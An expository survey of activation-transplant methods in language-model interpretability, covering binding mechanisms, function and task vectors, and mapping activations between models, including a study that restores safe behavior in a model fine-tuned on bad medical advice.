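Multiple-choice questions gave a different kind of result. The prompt listed the options before the question, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and the donor prompt swapped the letters. Feng and Steinhardt copied only the activations at the end of each option word and the space after it, where the text was the same in both prompts. If the model relied on binding IDs, this should have changed nothing, because the option words and their order were identical. But the model almost completely adopted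 the donor's pairing, so those activations must have encoded each option's letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this "direct binding".

This is positive evidence that the model solves a similar problem differently in multiple choice, which is also the format that separates function vectors most sharply. The comparison is imperfect because LLaMA 30B could not handle the reversed format, so the researchers used an instruction-tuned model, Tulu-13B, instead.

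#### A pointer with nothing to point to

Later work found that even ordinary binding changes with the length of the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one illustration, the recipient prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. After the researchers move the state at the last token, the answer reveals what the state carried:

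| Answer | What the inserted state carried |
|---|---|
| Jam | The position of the pair, second in the list |
| Ale | The name in the question, Ann |
| Pie | A pointer to the answer word |
| Tea | Nothing that affects the answer |

In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the models relied more on the name and the pointer. Earlier studies mostly used two or three groups, too few to reveal this difference.

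"Pie" is ambiguous, because the state might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the donor's answer to "cod", which appears nowhere in the recipient. Gemma 2 2B did not answer "cod" after a transplant at the last layer before retrieval, but it did after a transplant one layer later.

The success one layer later shows that the model can give an answer that its prompt does not contain. The same early-layer transplant had also worked when the target was present. These results rule out a wrong position or a weak intervention as the cause of the failure. At that layer, the state is a pointer that works only in a context containing the word it points to.

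### The same word from two places

In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) transplanted the activations of two copies of the word "France". In their example, Maria can study physics in France or Spain, or math in Germany or France. The next sentence repeats the list of countries without mentioning physics or math: "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France." The recipient prompt contains both sentences and then adds "She will go to France", which could continue with either physics or math.

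Copying the state of the first "France" from the repeated list into the ambiguous list made "physics" more likely, while copying the second made "math" more likely. The effect appeared across a range of models. Since the word was the same each time, the difference must have come from the surrounding text. A researcher who transplanted either state as the model's general representation of France would also transplant part of its original context.

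Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the states encode the particular subjects. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the recipient also mentions physics and math. The state from the first "France" might encode only something like "first pair", similar to a binding ID, which the model then uses to look up the subject in the recipient. Pairing the same countries with chemistry and history in the recipient would help distinguish these explanations. If the state from the first "France" then made the model favor "chemistry", it would be carrying a label that works in both texts.

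### An order defined by the prompt

*Context is King* (David and Fomin, July 2026) used prompts to override the calendar order of the days of the week, declaring a scrambled order the only valid one. Just before Gemma-31B answered, its average states for the seven days followed the scrambled order (rank correlation 0.87) and no longer the calendar order (−0.03).

They then replaced the state of the day named in the question with that of another day. Suppose that Friday follows Monday in the scrambled order. Inserting Monday's state should make the model answer "Friday" under that order and "Tuesday" in a prompt with the normal calendar. At the best layers, Gemma-31B gave the predicted answer every time in both kinds of prompt, across 42 pairs of days and two scrambled orders. Random vectors of the same size produced that answer at the chance rate of 0.14. Three of the seven models tested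 this way, all with at least 12 billion parameters, gave clean results in both kinds of prompt.

These results show that the model's answer depends on an order that exists only in the prompt. They don't show that Monday's state contains that order, because David and Fomin always took the donor state from the same context as the recipient. The state may contain only "Monday", and the model may get the order from the rest of the prompt.

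Inserting Monday's state from a normal-calendar prompt into a scrambled one would separate the two possibilities. If the model answered "Tuesday", the state would have included the calendar order. If it answered "Friday", the state would have carried the day's identity and the scrambled prompt would have supplied the order. A researcher who expected "Tuesday" would record "Friday" as a failed transplant, even though the state had worked correctly in its new context.

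## Whether transplant results hold in other models

Researchers who say that a finding about a language model generalizes may mean that a mechanism works across many kinds of prompts in that model, or that other models have the same mechanism. Transplanting activations between prompts within one model provides evidence only about that model.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that GPT-2 Small and Medium solve the task with Mary and John using the same circuit, or set of components, and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. Even if transplants showed that GPT-2's mechanism works for any names and any story, the finding would not describe how Pythia solves the task.

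The sample size for a claim about models in general is the number of models tested, so testing more prompts doesn't increase it. If a method works in all three models a team tries, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate across models still extends down to about 29%, the value of $p$ for which $p^3 = 0.025$. This interval assumes a random sample of models, but teams usually pick a few popular ones from related families.

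### Function vectors and task vectors in 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of vectors much more widely, in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, the past tense, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. The researchers inserted each vector into zero-shot prompts at every layer, kept the best result and compared it with the model's accuracy when given five examples. For function vectors, they first used settings like those of Todd and colleagues, then searched over 2 to 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64.

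The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which the vector reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are biased in the vectors' favor. They use the best of dozens of settings at each layer, measured on only 50 test items per task, and the thresholds don't subtract the model's performance without a vector.

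Results for function vectors varied widely between models with almost no pattern, except that translation out of English worked poorly in many of them. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but all seven were Llama or Qwen models, so size may not be the reason. Post-training improved the results for function vectors on average and worsened them for task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues also compared design features such as the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and type of attention, but none predicted where the methods would fail.

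The number of heads needed also varied. Todd and colleagues summed ten heads in GPT-J. In Mistral 7B v0.3, however, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. This gives little support to the idea that a few heads carry this task in Mistral.

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions about how transformers work, but their results are better evidence about the extraction procedures than about the models' representations. Better settings alone raised the share of function vectors that passed the 90% threshold from 20% to 52%, so many of the default failures occurred in models that had a usable vector. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that task vectors worked in Gemma 3 but function vectors did not. Success in two or three models is therefore weak evidence that a method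 will work in the next one, and a failure there may only mean that the settings need changing.

### Ways in which two models can share a mechanism

Even a successful replication doesn't establish what the models have in common. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so it is hardly useful to say that two models share "head 4 of layer 9". He proposes five kinds of correspondence instead. The examples in the table are invented.

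| Correspondence | What has to match | Example for antonym heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job that the components do | Both models have heads that restore antonyms in scrambled prompts |
| Positional | Their absolute or relative depth | The heads are about halfway through both models |
| Developmental | When they form during training | They appear after about 5 billion tokens |
| Relational | How they interact with other components | They read from heads that track the previous token |
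| Configurational | Their geometry in weights or activations | Their outputs have the same arrangement in both models |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum and the other kinds of correspondence as additional support. Replications of function vectors mostly establish functional correspondence, because researchers search for the attention heads separately in each model.

Trott tried the scheme on 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. A head's score is the share of its attention that goes to that token, averaged over every token in a sentence after the first. He computed the scores at 16 points during the training of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions with different random seeds, which set such things as the starting weights. In all four sizes, 1-back heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training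 steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. In the larger models, they appeared somewhat earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

The position of the heads was less consistent. Among the smallest models, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their positions had little in common across model sizes. If even such a simple head can form in different layers of near-identical models, the best layer for a transplant in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the best layer varied widely.

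Trott reports that the training curves correlate at 0.99 on average for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The similar timing of the rise is better evidence than these correlations, since any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and acknowledges that he did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

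### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They create variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer, the score, which they call congruity, is

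$$C = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to favor either variant, so $p$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, $C$ is 0.

The congruity score was calibrated on transformers built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted to find duplicates. With 100 variants of each design, congruity was high within a design, averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the task with Mary and John, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families but 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. At 0.13, a model was closer to its own variant about 94% of the time.

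This result agrees with the earlier circuit studies but is not fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used those studies to choose which components to change. The score may also depend on how large the changes are. If the changes were very small, a model would always be closest to its own variant, even if the other model used the same algorithm.

Under certain conditions, similar representations provably imply a similar algorithm. This guarantee weakens as the description of the algorithm becomes more abstract, because more implementations fit it. So many implementations fit a description such as "answers correctly" that similarity between two models' representations is almost no evidence of whether both models fit it.

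### Copying activations into a fine-tuned model

Researchers can also transplant activations from one model into another. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes cross-model patching in which both models process the same prompt. Such transplants are simplest when one model is a further-trained copy of the other, because a given direction is then likely to mean much the same in both. Transfers from post-trained models to their base models, and from language models to vision-language models built from them, relied on this similarity.

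A forum post from August 2026 describes such a transplant into a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researcher ran the fine-tuned model and the original on the same questions and searched for components that made the fine-tuned model favor safe answers when their activations were copied from the original. The researcher selected 17 of the 784 attention heads this way, all in layers 12 to 19, and then had a language model judge the written answers to 36 new questions without telling it which condition had produced each one.

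| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, safety instruction in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying the heads nearly restored the original model's behavior. Putting three examples in the prompt achieved most of the same improvement without access to the model's internals, but it left more unsafe answers.

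The transplant shows that much of the difference between the two models passes through about 2% of the heads, but not that those heads carry a general disposition to give safe advice. The original model was processing the same question, so its heads could have supplied the content of its own safe answer. Quirke's same-answer control addresses this problem. Copying the heads' activations from a different medical question would help distinguish a general disposition from the content of a particular answer.

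The researcher also argues that the bad behavior is easier to remove than to install. But the attempt to install it used a different method, adding a single direction to the original model instead of copying heads from the fine-tuned one, so the asymmetry could come from the methods. The attempt also shows that a score can be misleading. On multiple-choice questions, the original model's preference for the safe option fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 without the change and 12 when a random direction was added.

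The same procedure also worked on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, though it seemed to fail at first because a limit chosen for Qwen stopped the search too early. Once the researcher loosened the limit, safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama.

### Translating between different coordinates

Models trained separately don't share coordinates. One network might store a country in the first entry of its state and a city in the second, while another does the reverse. Copying $(1, 0)$ from one to the other would then turn a country into a city, although both networks represent the same things. The states may also differ in length. Researchers therefore run both models on the same texts and fit a map from the states of model A to those of model B:

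$$h_B \approx W h_A + b$$

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted such maps between models of different sizes in the same family. Running the first layers of GPT-2 Small and then the later layers of GPT-2 Medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), about as good as the small model alone (3.07) but worse than the medium one (2.77). Going from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version in the same way gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36, respectively).

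They also moved steering vectors, directions that change a model's behavior, between the two Gemma models. These vectors were meant to make the model reply in another language. Some worked almost as well as the receiving model's own vectors, and others hardly worked at all. Results were better for more common languages.

A state mapped from one model to another can closely resemble the real one and still be unusable. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped states from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. The mapped states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own states. On questions that require combining several facts, the larger model was right 8.8% of the time by itself and 9.3% when the researchers added a small amount of the mapped state, a difference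 well within the margin of error. Replacing its state entirely reduced accuracy to 0.3%, or 0.8% after they corrected the vectors' length. Reinserting the model's own states did not change the results, so the insertion procedure itself did not cause the drop.

A cosine similarity of 0.97 still leaves an error whose length is about 23% of the state's, and this error may include much of what distinguishes one question from another. Mapped states from the wrong questions did about as well as those from the right ones, which suggests that they gave the larger model little usable information about the question. But the experiment was very unlikely to show a benefit, because the larger model already had the full question and did no better when the smaller model passed on information in words.

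### What a learned map adds to the inference

When activations are transplanted from one model to another through a map, the result depends on the map as well as the two models. If the map was trained on examples of the behavior under study, the map itself may produce an effect that appears to come from the source model.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, moved steering vectors between Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, they fitted the map $T$ on the same pairs of contrasting texts that defined the concept. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_0$ are a model's states for the two texts in a pair, a common way to build the source model's vector is to average $\lambda_1^s - \lambda_0^s$. Applying a well-fitted map then gives

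$$\operatorname{mean}\big(\lambda_1^s - \lambda_0^s\big)\,T \;\approx\; \operatorname{mean}\big(\lambda_1^t - \lambda_0^t\big)$$

The right-hand side is the target model's own vector, so the transfer would work even if the source model represented the concept quite differently, as long as the map fitted the texts. This may be why the results were so close. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, Llama 2's probability for the matching answers rose from 63.8% to 91.2% with its own vector and to 91.4% with Qwen2's. Huang and colleagues also report that a map fitted on one concept works for others, which is much better evidence of a shared structure.

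Training the map on the final answer creates a bigger problem, because the map can succeed even when the two networks represent unrelated things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (ICML 2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu connected a network trained only on plain colored images to one that recognized gray handwritten digits. They trained a simple layer between them to turn each of ten colors into a matching digit. The combination reached 100% accuracy, although the colored images contained no digits. Clusters of random noise worked too, because the layer only had to turn each signal into a state that the second network already classified as a particular digit. Smith and colleagues add that a failure is equally ambiguous, because a better map might exist.

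Researchers have several ways to limit what the map can contribute:

- **Fit it on unrelated material.** *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes maps fitted on ten million tokens of general text. *PRISM* (2026) describes one for steering models that use software tools, fitted only on harmless requests.
- **Fit it on token vectors alone.** In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), the map came from the vectors that two models assign to tokens before any processing. Steering vectors moved this way within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families mostly had effects similar to the originals.
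- **Check what each network ignores.** *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a test that takes into account which changes to the input leave each network's state the same. It could tell apart networks that relied on different cues.
- **Require swaps in both directions.** Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation for each model and swaps part of the rotated state both ways. A one-way map can succeed by using information that the source model holds but doesn't act on. Grant still trains the rotations on the models' behavior, so they could contribute something themselves, though a rotation has much less freedom than an unrestricted map.

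To test task representations, a researcher could fit the map on ordinary text and then use it to transfer two vectors, one for antonyms and one for another task. If the receiving model produced antonyms only with the antonym vector, the information about which task to do must have come from the source model, because the map was the same both times.
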